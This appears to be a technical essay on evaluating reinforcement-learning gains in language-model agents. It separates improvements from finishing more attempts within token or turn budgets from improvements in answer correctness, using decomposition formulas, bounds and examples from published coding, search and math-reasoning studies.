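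The model also improved on questions outside the training set. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, accuracy rose from 55.6% before reinforcement learning to 71.3% after it. Some of that rise may also come from the model finishing more often, so the same curves are needed for the test questions.

### When finishing rises more than accuracy

In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted a 30-billion-parameter search model to medical questions in Chinese. For two sets of difficult web-search questions, they report its termination rate, which is the share of questions it completes within its limits on tool calls and context. The last row of the table below shows accuracy divided by this rate.

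| | Chinese, before RL | Chinese, after RL | English, before RL | English, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination rate | 67.6% | 72.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy | 55.36% | 57.55% | 45.47% | 47.03% |
| Accuracy divided by termination rate | 81.9% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 74.1% |

On the Chinese questions, the model's completion rate rose by 4.9 points, but its accuracy rose by only 2.2. On the English questions, completion rose by 5.5 points and accuracy by 1.6. If only completed attempts could be right, the share of completed attempts that were right fell on both sets. That could easily happen without any loss of ability, because the newly completed questions were probably harder than the rest.

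That assumption may be wrong, though, because Lin and colleagues describe a rule that takes the model back one turn and forces it to answer when it passes the context limit. If the rule applied in these tests, some correct answers came from attempts that the termination rate doesn't count. If 20% of the forced answers were right, correctness among completed attempts would be about 72% both before and after training on the Chinese questions, and would fall only from 64% to 63% on the English ones. The developer has to log forced answers separately to tell which reading is right. Under either reading, the tests don't show that completed work became more accurate on average.

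Changing how the model handled context overflow had a much larger effect than reinforcement learning. When the context grew too long, Lin and colleagues deleted the record of earlier tool calls and let the same trained model restart the question within its remaining tool budget. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on each set of questions, to 67.13% on the Chinese and 57.61% on the English. Evidently, the model was able to answer many of the questions it had failed.

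Separate curves also helped Lin and colleagues choose a reward. They first added credit for correct formatting whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend, a difference that a chart of total reward alone could have hidden. By their account, the model had learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before its context ran out. They then gave 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format and 0 for a wrong answer, and both curves rose.

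### Cases where the log changes the diagnosis

*CoTrace* reports a real case much like the invented training run. It tested three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on 300 software repairs, using a simple harness that none of the versions had trained in.

| 300 repairs | Earlier model | After imitating successful attempts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 108 | 155 | 84 |
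| Patch fails | 88 | 71 | 106 |
| Patch passes | 104 | 74 | 110 |
| Submission rate | 64.0% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| Correctness once submitted | 54.2% | 51.0% | 50.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model produced 24 more patches and solved six more tasks. Its patches were no more likely to be right, and the six extra solutions are well within chance. One clear improvement in the log is that attempts that failed on formatting fell from 55 to 15. But if all of those attempts ended without a patch, the number that produced no patch for some other reason rose from 53 to 69. This rise isn't visible in the total of 84 attempts without a patch. Recording which limit ended each attempt would show whether the 69 were running out of turns.

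The model trained by imitation solved 74 software repair tasks, down from 104 for the earlier model, mostly because it submitted fewer patches. If it had submitted as often as the earlier model and 51.0% of its patches had still been correct, it would have solved about 98. When the developers ran it in the harness that had been adapted alongside it, attempts without a patch fell from 155 to 64 and it solved 105 tasks. The model mainly had trouble with an unfamiliar harness, but someone who saw only the first score might have discarded it.

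The log also helps rule out causes, such as the token budget in the *CoTrace* runs whose prompt lacked submission instructions. The fault there was in the software that assembled the prompt, which replaced the environment's instructions with a raw task description and overwrote the only remaining message that mentioned how to submit.

The model whose reward rises most during training isn't always the best one. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, each agent had 12 hours to continue the basic training of a 1-billion-parameter model. Every resulting model then went through the same five hours of reinforcement learning and was tested on mathematics, programming and science. Zhou and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning mostly taught the models the answer format. The training reward of the base model, which had no extra training beforehand, rose from 0.002 to 0.131, but the model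 scored only 0.095 on the tests. The three best models already used the right format, and their training reward stayed flat or fell. The best of them scored 0.319 on the tests.

The three weakest models scored between 0.039 and 0.051, about half the base model's score. Some had learned to imitate long reasoning but not to finish it within 16,000 tokens, while others never wrote code in the form the tests required. Both failures score 0, but only the first is a problem of length. The agent that trained the best model caught both problems during development. It noticed that the model was writing complete programs where the tests required functions, so it added training examples with functions. It also chose the training schedule that let the model finish within 16,000 tokens more often.

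Even without a log, a score can be low enough to suggest missing answers. The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing would score 0.25 on average, but one model scored 0.06. If its answers were no better than guesses, it gave a gradable answer to only about a quarter of the questions.

### Why length doesn't settle the question

In the first stage of *LiteResearcher*, tool calls and tokens per attempt fell sharply as the loops disappeared, and accuracy on GAIA levelled off at 64.7%. In the second stage, tool calls and tokens rose again, and accuracy reached 68.3%. Accuracy therefore improved both when attempts were getting shorter and when they were getting longer. The longer attempts may not have caused the later improvement, since the second stage also used harder questions and larger limits.

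A long attempt can be a loop or a long search that is still ruling out answers. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, the model had to identify an author from six scattered clues, and it spent over a hundred steps ruling out more than 20 candidates. At step 113 it began to search for the strangest clue, a childhood nightmare about a wolf. It soon found Melissa Marr, checked the other clues, and answered at step 140. If the budget had run out at step 112, the attempt would have had the same end state as a loop. Counting repeated tool calls helps distinguish the two. Qu and colleagues removed any example in which the same call appeared more than three times from the set their model imitated before reinforcement learning.

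Short attempts are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can save steps by skipping useless searches or by skipping checks. In another example, the model had to count the days between two dates, and an online calculator gave 2,983. The model then counted by hand and submitted the correct answer, 2,965. Without this check, the attempt would have been shorter and still have ended in a gradable submission, but the answer could have been wrong.

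## Splitting the gain into finishing and correctness

A formula divides a gain in mean reward into a finishing part and a correctness part that add up to it exactly. The size of each part depends partly on an arbitrary choice within the formula and partly on which tasks the model finishes that it didn't before.

### The formula

Write s for the submission rate and c for correctness once submitted, with a subscript 0 for the earlier model and 1 for the trained model. Mean reward is s × c, so

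gain = s₁c₁ − s₀c₀ = (s₁ − s₀) × c₁ + s₀ × (c₁ − c₀).

The finishing part, (s₁ − s₀) × c₁, is the change in the submission rate multiplied by the trained model's correctness. The correctness part, s₀ × (c₁ − c₀), is the earlier model's submission rate multiplied by the change in correctness. In the invented training run, the submission rate rose from 50% to 85% and correctness fell from 50% to 48%. The finishing part is 0.35 × 0.48 = +0.168, and the correctness part is 0.50 × (−0.02) = −0.010. Together they equal the gain of 0.158.

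The formula in effect inserts an imaginary model between the two real ones. It submits as often as the earlier model and, when it submits, is right as often as the trained one, so it scores 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.240. The drop from the earlier model's 0.250 to 0.240 comes only from correctness, and the rise from 0.240 to the trained model's 0.408 comes only from finishing. But the imaginary model could just as well have the trained model's submission rate and the earlier model's correctness. It would then score 0.425, making the finishing part +0.175 and the correctness part −0.017.

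The two answers differ by the cross term, (s₁ − s₀) × (c₁ − c₀), which is −0.007 here. This term is zero unless both factors change, and it can't be attributed to either one alone.

| Invented example: cross term goes to | Finishing | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | +0.168 | −0.010 |
| Half to each | +0.172 | −0.014 |
| Correctness | +0.175 | −0.017 |

Choosing an order means making an assumption about how often the extra submissions would have been right if correctness had not changed. The previous section's estimates of 54% and 66% for *LiteResearcher* come from applying the formula in each order to the same pair of curves. A developer who reports only one estimate makes this assumption without telling the reader. It is safer to report both and draw only conclusions that hold under both.

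The problem is older than language models. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to the rates within each group. She used averages of the two populations as weights, which is equivalent to dividing the cross term equally between the two parts. Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced in 1973 to study wage differences.

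Taking logarithms removes the cross term by turning the product into a sum. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare models by correct answers per 1,000 tokens, splitting the difference between two models into completion rate, correctness once complete and average length. With a limit of 32,768 tokens on a set of logic puzzles, many models did worse than OpenAI's o3 mainly because their finished answers were wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost most through truncation. In the invented run, mean reward grew by a factor of 1.632, which is 1.70 for finishing times 0.96 for correctness. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method fails on any task that a model never finishes or never gets right, which means it works for whole benchmarks but rarely for single tasks.

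### Easy and hard tasks

The formula treats all submissions alike, but when a model finishes more often, the additional submissions usually come from harder tasks. Suppose the 200 tasks in the invented run are 100 easy and 100 hard ones, with five attempts at each.

| Invented example | Easy, earlier | Easy, trained | Hard, earlier | Hard, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
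| Submissions | 400 | 450 | 100 | 400 |
| Submissions that pass | 230 | 288 | 20 | 120 |
| Submission rate | 80% | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Correctness once submitted | 57.5% | 64% | 20% | 30% |

The totals are the same as before, but the trained model is now right more often on both kinds of task. Its overall correctness still falls from 50% to 48%, because hard tasks make up 47% of its submissions but only 20% of the earlier model's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the trained model had kept the earlier model's mix of submissions, its overall correctness would have risen to 57.2%.

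To correct for the mix, the developer applies the formula to each group and averages the results. For the easy tasks, the finishing part is 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.064 and the correctness part is 0.80 × 0.065 = 0.052. For the hard tasks, they are 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.180 and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020. Both groups contain the same number of attempts, so the averages are +0.122 for finishing and +0.036 for correctness. The calculation without groups gave −0.010 for correctness because it also counted a 0.046 loss that came only from the harder mix.

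Grouping makes the order matter more. If the cross term goes to correctness instead, finishing contributes +0.089 and correctness +0.069, so finishing accounts for 77% or 56% of the gain, depending on the order. The gap arises because the submission rate on hard tasks quadrupled while correctness rose by half. The extra submissions on those tasks contribute 0.12 at the earlier model's correctness or 0.18 at the trained model's. In both orders, though, the trained model's work has improved, which the calculation without groups did not show.

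The developer should assign tasks to groups before looking at the attempts used for the split. If "hard" means that the earlier model failed in those same attempts, the group will include ordinary tasks on which it was unlucky, and results on these will seem to improve when any model tries them again. The developer can avoid this by grouping tasks according to separate attempts by the earlier model or a difficulty rating that came with the tasks.

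The correctness part of +0.036 has a standard error of about 0.014 if all attempts are independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the five attempts at each task are not independent. A better estimate comes from repeatedly drawing 200 tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's attempts together for both models, and recalculating the split each time.

### Comparing like with like

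Tasks within each of the two broad groups may still differ in difficulty. A developer can go further by comparing only tasks that both models finish, splitting the gain task by task, or calculating the lowest and highest values consistent with the data.

A matched comparison keeps only tasks on which both models nearly always submit, such as at least seven times in eight. Finishing can then explain almost none of the difference in their scores. The comparison assumes that these tasks represent the others, which is doubtful because they are mostly ones that were easy for the earlier model. In the invented run, matching would keep many easy tasks and almost no hard ones, so it would show something like the 6.5-point rise on easy tasks and miss the 10-point rise on hard ones. With short budgets, too few tasks may be left to compare.

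Splitting task by task keeps every task. It assumes that, on each task, the attempts that finish are as likely to be right as the unfinished ones would have been. This assumption can fail if the model finishes mainly when it finds a quick solution. The method also needs many attempts per task. If the earlier model had a 20% chance of submitting on every hard task, it would submit nothing in five attempts at about a third of them, so its correctness rate there would be undefined. The formula's usual order still gives a result, because it multiplies the undefined change in correctness by the earlier model's submission rate of zero. But this attributes the whole gain on those tasks to finishing, which is equivalent to assuming that the earlier model would have been as accurate as the trained one if it had finished.

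Bounds require fewer assumptions. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed them for the Job Corps, a large US job-training programme that had been tested in a randomized experiment. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme might affect who had one. A difference in wages could therefore reflect a change in who was working as well as better pay, much as a difference between submissions could reflect a change in which tasks were submitted as well as better work.

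Lee's method assumes that the treatment affects employment in the same direction for everyone, so anyone who would have had a job without the programme would also have one with it. The treated workers therefore include some who would have worked anyway and some who work only because of the programme. We know how many are in the second group, but not which workers they are. Removing that many people from the top of the wage distribution gives the lowest possible average wage for those who would have worked anyway, and removing them from the bottom gives the highest. Lee found that the programme probably raised wages, and describes the method as suitable for any evaluation where some people's results are missing non-randomly.

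In the invented run, the trained model makes 350 extra submissions. If all of them passed, only 58 of the other 500 submissions passed, or 11.6%. If all of them failed, 408 of the other 500 passed, or 81.6%. The earlier model's rate of 50% is well inside this range, so the totals alone don't show whether the work improved. Separating easy tasks from hard ones makes this much easier to tell.

| Invented example | Earlier model's correctness | Trained model, lowest | Trained model, highest |
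|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 50% | 11.6% | 81.6% |
| Easy tasks | 57.5% | 59.5% | 72% |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 0% | 100% |

On the easy tasks, where there are only 50 extra submissions, the trained model is two points ahead even in the worst case. That margin could still be due to chance, because the bounds account for missing submissions but not for sampling error. On the hard tasks, where three-quarters of the trained model's submissions are extra, the bounds are too wide to be useful. Combining the groups puts the correctness part of the gain between −0.012 and +0.138, compared with −0.192 and +0.158 without grouping the tasks.

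The assumption behind the bounds would fail if training made the model finish some tasks more often and others less often. The developer can check for this by looking for tasks on which the submission rate fell. Such drops are common with models that learn to write longer answers.

### Twenty released models

The most detailed split so far comes from Yang's comparison of twenty released models with their starting models. The released models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their starting models all reasoned at length before answering. Every model wrote eight answers to each problem at the same sampling settings. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Yang scored the answers at limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, at the limit used in each model's training, and at the next larger limit.

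He splits the gain into finishing, reliability and reach. Reliability is correctness once submitted, and finishing takes the cross term, as in the first formula above. Reach is meant to capture new ability. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight attempts and every answer is wrong. For a test of n problems,

reach = (A − B)/n,

where A is the trained model's total pass rate on problems that the earlier model left unsolved, and B is the earlier model's total pass rate on problems that the trained model left unsolved. Subtracting B corrects for luck. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will still fail all eight 43% of the time, so each model will seem to solve a few problems that the other can't.

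Finishing accounts for 82% of the change at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (95% interval 77% to 86%). Its share is 71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500, where finished answers were usually right already. Yang adds up the sizes of both gains and losses, so the 82% is not the share of an improvement that came from finishing. The losses include those of some models trained with long budgets, which finish less often at 4,000 tokens than the models they started from. If the cross term were assigned to reliability, finishing's share would fall below half in only three combinations of model, test and budget, all on physics at 16,000 tokens.

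The results change when each model has the same token budget as in training. Four of the twenty are budget-bound, meaning their starting models still often ran out of tokens at that limit. The starting models of the other sixteen finished at least 93% of their answers.

| Physics, at the training budget | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four budget-bound models | +0.078 | +0.002 |
| The other sixteen | +0.002 | +0.032 |
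| All twenty | +0.017 | +0.026 |

Finishing accounts for most of the gain in the four budget-bound models, but reliability also improves. The original calculation attributed only +0.002 to reliability. On problems that both models finished at least seven times in eight, reliability contributes +0.021 and finishing about +0.059. The averages depend heavily on ProRL v2, which contributes almost two-thirds of the finishing gain. Its share of finished answers rose from 45% to 99%. Its reliability part changes from −0.026 before matching to +0.023 after it, a reversal like the one between the two calculations for the invented run.

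The mix of tasks can also exaggerate reliability. QuestA, a model trained with partial solutions in its prompts, finished 63% of its answers on a set of 276 competition problems, compared with 93% for its starting model. The problems on which it still finished were probably easier on average. Its reliability part is +0.189 before matching and +0.087 after, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappears. Matching is therefore as important when the submission rate falls as when it rises.

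The improvement in correctness seems real for the sixteen models that had enough room in training. Reliability on matched problems also rose in all sixteen, and in twelve it rose by more than chance would explain. Part of this may come from the form of the answers. In a sample of 40 problems where the trained model did better, 12 of the comparisons differed only in things like units, a missing box or how the answer was written. But a more lenient grading model reduced the reliability part of the gain by only about 8% on average, so form probably explains a small share of the improvement.

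Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In most cases the starting model also solved the problem when it had more attempts, or the difference disappeared when both models tried again. Only five cases, or 3.5%, remained as real differences in physics.

But the definition of reach is strict. If the starting model never gets a problem right but leaves even one of its eight attempts unfinished, the formula counts the trained model's gain on that problem as finishing or reliability. Among the 16 pairs where Yang could measure this, such problems account for about a tenth of the gain when the budget was ample and a third when it was tight. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved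 would raise the reach of ProRL v2 from roughly zero to 0.067, while the other models would stay at about 0.02 or below.

### A controlled run

Released models differ in their data, algorithms and length of training, so Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems for sixty updates, with a limit of about 12,000 tokens. On 87 hard problems that it had not trained on, its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.26. The share of answers it finished rose from 39% to 69%, while reliability stayed at 0.38. On the 49 problems that it finished at least once both before and after training, reliability changed by zero, give or take about three points. Almost all of the gain on new problems therefore came from finishing more answers.

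The result was different on the training problems that had earned the model some reward, where finishing and reliability both rose sharply from low starting points, making the cross term large. Finishing accounts for 71% of the gain if we assign it the cross term, 50% if we split the term equally, and 29% if we assign the term to reliability. The data therefore support only the statement that both improved. Reporting only the 71% or the 29% figure could make either finishing or better answers look like the main source of the gain.

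Yang attributes the difference between new and old problems to the fact that finishing earns reward on every problem, while the physics varies from one to the next. Finishing explained 48% of the differences in reward within groups of attempts early in training, and 21% once the model finished most of the time. This fits another training run, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, in which the model learned less about finishing and gained about 3.5 points of reliability on matched problems. Only one run had that limit, and it stopped after forty updates, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

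He also tried to teach the model the physical setup of the problems, which means choosing principles and quantities before doing any algebra. He tried five methods, including hints in the prompt and a stronger solver's derivations. All five changed how the model behaved in training, but none of the four he could evaluate properly did better on new problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Training repeatedly on the same 60 hard problems raised the solve rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but had no effect on the others. The runs were short, mostly with one repetition each, so he could have missed gains of less than about three points.

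### How the budget changes the result

Splitting the gain compares two models at one token budget, and the result can reverse at another. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and tested it on problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition. The trained model scored 34.8 points higher than its starting model at 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower at 64,000.

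At the smaller budget, the starting model almost never finished, so s₀ is close to zero and the formula assigns nearly the whole gain to finishing, however much the trained model's reasoning had improved. At the larger budget, the starting model finished about 93% of the time, and the trained model used only about 5,000 tokens on average. Running out of tokens can't explain the trained model's lower score, so the loss must be in correctness. The trained model had learned to write short answers and didn't use the extra tokens, while the starting model solved more problems with the larger budget.

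Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately chose limits that the starting models often exceeded, so their models resemble the four budget-bound ones in Yang's study more than the other sixteen. The loss at 64,000 tokens was much smaller when the training problems were easy enough to finish. Training with an 8,000-token limit on simple word problems raised scores by 11.6 points when the models were tested at 8,000 tokens and lowered them by 6.8 at 64,000, while training on harder competition problems raised them by 41.3 and lowered them by 22.3. The loss was also smaller on other kinds of test. On graduate-level science questions, a model trained with the 8,000-token limit came within about two points of its starting model at 64,000 tokens, with much shorter answers.

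Yang recommends comparing a trained model with its starting model at the training budget or above. On AIME, the trained model looks best at exactly the training budget, so one such comparison isn't enough. Anyone who plans to use a model with more tokens than it had in training should repeat the split at the larger budget.

### Whether better correctness means new ability

If the correctness part is positive, the trained model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems that the earlier model solved only occasionally. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems. Most of them study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes.

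Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models solve more problems than their starting models when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Of 25 of the hardest questions that one starting model solved in a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, so the starting models weren't simply guessing. They conclude that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

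Large values of k also hide differences in finishing. A model that submits an answer in only one attempt out of five is almost certain to submit at least once in 128 attempts. The starting model can therefore catch up with the trained model at large k whether it trailed at small k because it ran out of tokens or because its finished answers were unreliable. Catching up suggests that the trained model has little new ability, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finishing and how much from correctness.

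The opposite view draws on ProRL, a much longer training run by Nvidia researchers, who reported that prolonged training does extend the set of problems a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop ProRL, counted the problems that ProRL's second version had gained and lost, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. The trained model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

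The results varied by task. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. Some of these gains and losses will be luck, since a model that solves a problem on average once in 1,024 attempts will miss it in 37% of tests of that length. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

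Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found evidence for both views in two small models. They grouped mathematics problems by how often the starting model solved them in 256 attempts. After training, the success rate rose by 36.6 points on training problems the model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.5 points on those it had never solved. The model also stopped solving some problems it had rarely solved before. A likely reason is that a group of eight attempts at such a problem usually contains no success, so the updates come entirely from easier problems. This uneven improvement is another reason to split the gain by difficulty.

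They also trained the starting model to imitate correct answers. Its test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.4% when it imitated its own correct answers, and to 74.2% when it imitated the trained model's, close to the trained model's 74.8%. The trained model's correct answers therefore contained something useful that the starting model's lacked, even though both came from problems of the same kind.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find what that might be. They let a 4-billion-parameter starting model write answers to 120 AIME problems, and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain alone.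 Most of the rest came from later choices.

Finishing can't explain much of that gain. About 12% of answers from ordinary sampling contained no final answer. If that rate applies to this model on all 120 problems, finishing every attempt would account for at most a quarter of the gain, even if the newly finished answers were correct as often as the trained model's. The rest is improved correctness, which seems to depend on a few decisions that the starting model seldom makes unaided. Yang found something similar in physics. In 26 cases where one step decided the result, the starting model had written that step in at least one of its own attempts. In 17 of those cases, though, some of its wrong answers contained the step but didn't carry it through. Whether making the right decision more often counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but either way a user with one attempt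 is more likely to get a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning may expand what a model can solve more when combined with outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first had each model attempt every problem 256 times to find the limits of what it could solve. They then trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near those limits, continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5. The difference could come from the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems or the combination with reinforcement learning. Yang's attempts to supply knowledge had no such effect,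 but they were much shorter and used physics instead of mathematics.

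## Grading unfinished work and matching the chance to finish

Splitting a gain shows how much of it came from finishing more often, but not how good the unfinished attempts were. When the earlier model ran out of budget, it may have had a working patch that it never submitted, or nothing useful. The finishing part of the split is the same size in both cases, although a model that only needs to learn to submit has much less to learn.

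To tell better work from more finished work, a developer can grade whatever an attempt has produced when its budget runs out. The developer can also rerun the earlier model with a larger budget, or give it the answer format or submission reminder that the trained model learned. These tests remove different obstacles, so they can give different results for the same pair of models.

### Grading the work at cut-off

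The developer saves the artifact as soon as an attempt hits a limit, before any software clears the workspace. The verifier then runs the same tests on it as on a submission. The developer logs the result in a separate column, so that the attempt still counts as truncated. Truncated attempts from both models need to be saved, tested and logged in this way.

The developers of *SWE-Master* did this during training. They had first taught a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate successful software repairs. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with limits of 150 turns, about 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes per attempt. Early on, about 20% of attempts ran out of budget, and 24.3% of those had already fixed the fault. As a share of all attempts, that is

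0.20 × 0.243 ≈ 0.049.

Submitting the existing patches would therefore have raised the success rate by about 4.9 points without any change to the code. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.6 points in total, from 57.8% to 61.4%. The two figures come from different tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a rise of a few points in training reward could clearly come from submitting alone. The remaining truncated attempts, about 15% of the total, had no working fix, so submitting everything would have added three wrong patches for every right one.

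The developers blame the missing submissions mainly on the model's lack of confidence, which kept it writing and rerunning tests after it had fixed the bug. In other attempts, the model wrote tests stricter than the task required and then couldn't pass them.

### Paying half for a right patch

Attempts that ran out of budget before the model submitted a patch initially earned nothing. Average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The developers then introduced forced submission, which grades the code as it stands when the budget runs out. A correct patch earns 1 if the model submitted it and 0.5 if the budget ran out first, while an incorrect patch earns 0 in both cases.

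The lower rate preserves an incentive to submit on time. If a patch has probability p of being correct, submitting it earns an average reward of p, while letting the budget run out earns 0.5p. Further work that uses up the budget is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance that the patch is correct.

The rule also changes what the model can learn from a group of attempts. *SWE-Master* makes four attempts at each task, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other three. The table shows the advantages in three invented groups.

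| Invented group of four | Right, submitted | Right at cut-off | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right at cut-off, 3 wrong | – | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 1 right submitted, 1 right at cut-off, 2 wrong | +0.83 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| 2 right submitted, 1 right at cut-off, 1 wrong | +0.50 | −0.17 | −0.83 |

If unsubmitted work earned no reward, the model would learn nothing from the group in the top row. With half reward, the update reinforces the attempt that fixed the fault, but also everything else in that attempt, including any needless testing that kept the model from submitting. In the bottom row, where two other attempts submitted correct patches, the update discourages the attempt that ran out before submitting. The rule therefore discourages unfinished work more strongly as the model gets better at the task.

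The developers compared forced submission with the method used by DeepSWE, another coding agent, which gives truncated attempts a reward of zero and masks them, keeping them out of the update. On their model, masking made reward fall steadily and then led to collapse, while forced submission at half reward gave stable growth. They suggest that masking worked for DeepSWE because it trained on easier tasks and without a long imitation stage. The two methods differ both in the reward for unfinished work and in whether that work enters the update, so the comparison doesn't show which difference prevented the collapse.

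The half reward didn't teach the model to stop early. Its attempts grew longer during training, and in the final evaluation they clustered between 120 and 140 turns, close to the limit of 150. The model trained only by imitation tended to submit sooner. The 3.6-point gain therefore probably doesn't come from simply submitting earlier, although the trained model may have become better at submitting just in time. During reinforcement learning, the environment displayed the number of remaining turns after each turn.

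Other developers have chosen different rates. Liu and colleagues gave no reward for code that their repair agent never submitted. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one model in four kinds of environment, uses a rate of 0.8 in three of them and zero in the fourth. For a patch that already has a 40% chance of being right, the last column of the table shows how high that chance must rise to justify using up the budget.

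| Reward for a right artifact at cut-off | Example | Lost by not submitting it | Chance needed to justify running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Liu and colleagues | 1 | none is high enough |
| 0.5 | *SWE-Master* | 0.5 | above 80% |
| 0.8 | *Maco-RL* | 0.2 | above 50% |

A rate of zero gives the model the strongest incentive to submit, which suits a product that discards unsubmitted work. A higher rate gives more credit for the repair itself but weakens the incentive to learn when to stop.

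Under forced submission, reward still depends partly on whether the model finishes. If the model submits the same correct patches itself instead of being cut off, the reward for each one doubles. In *SWE-Master*'s early training, this could have added about 2.4 points to mean reward, half as much as under a rule that gives cut-off work no reward. To compare the quality of the work, the developer should count every correct artifact as 1, whatever reward it received in training.

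### Work caught in the middle of an edit

A single test at cut-off can miss good work if, for example, the model had a working patch ten turns earlier and was halfway through tidying it when the budget ran out. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how often patches break and recover in this way. They ran five models on software repairs, saved the code after every step, and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. The models never saw the results, so the testing couldn't influence their work.

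Depending on the model and the tasks, 3% to 31% of runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and then repaired it. Another 1% to 8% broke it and ended with a wrong patch. If the budget had run out while the patch was broken, a test at cut-off would have recorded a failure. The problem was worst for the model Laguna-XS.2 on repairs in several programming languages, where only 61% of runs that reached a correct patch kept it correct.

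Models also tend to keep working long after they have a correct patch. When Qwen3-Coder solved a task in SWE-bench Verified, it typically had a correct patch by step 30 and stopped at step 48. A 40-step limit would have ended such a run without a submission, even though the code had been correct for ten steps. In the main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch.

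Giving an attempt full credit because any one of its versions passed overstates what the model can do unaided, since finding that version requires the hidden tests, which neither the model nor its user has. Cim and colleagues distinguish producing a correct fix from recognizing that it is complete, and the model needs to do both to be useful on its own. About half to two-thirds of the steps after the first correct patch went into checking it, and some of that checking was necessary. The share of attempts with any correct version is therefore an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve, and the share that is correct at cut-off is a more conservative estimate. If the two differ widely, the developer can also grade the last version that passed the model's own tests, since a real system could select that version.

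### Giving the earlier model more room

Grading at cut-off works for code because a half-finished attempt leaves files to grade, but a half-finished solution to a physics problem may contain no answer. For tasks like the physics problem, the developer can let the earlier model continue with a larger budget and see whether it solves the problem.

Yang's rerun with 64,000 tokens is a test of this kind. On the problems picked at 4,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 0.44 to 0.80, above the trained models' 0.68. On those picked at 8,000, they rose from 0.38 to 0.59, below the trained models' 0.65. Yang used four of each model's eight answers to pick the problems and the other four to score both models. Scoring the answers he used to pick the problems would have exaggerated the trained models' lead, because some problems would have qualified only by luck.

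The rerun doesn't show that the starting models are better, because the trained models' scores come from the tight budget and might also have improved with 64,000 tokens. Yang also chose problems on which finishing had improved, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. The starting models still failed on many problems with the larger budget. Yang looked separately at problems that a starting model had never solved at the training budget but had sometimes failed to finish. Of the ones that the trained models got right, the starting models solved 44% with 64,000 tokens where the training budget had been tight, and only 8% where it had been ample.

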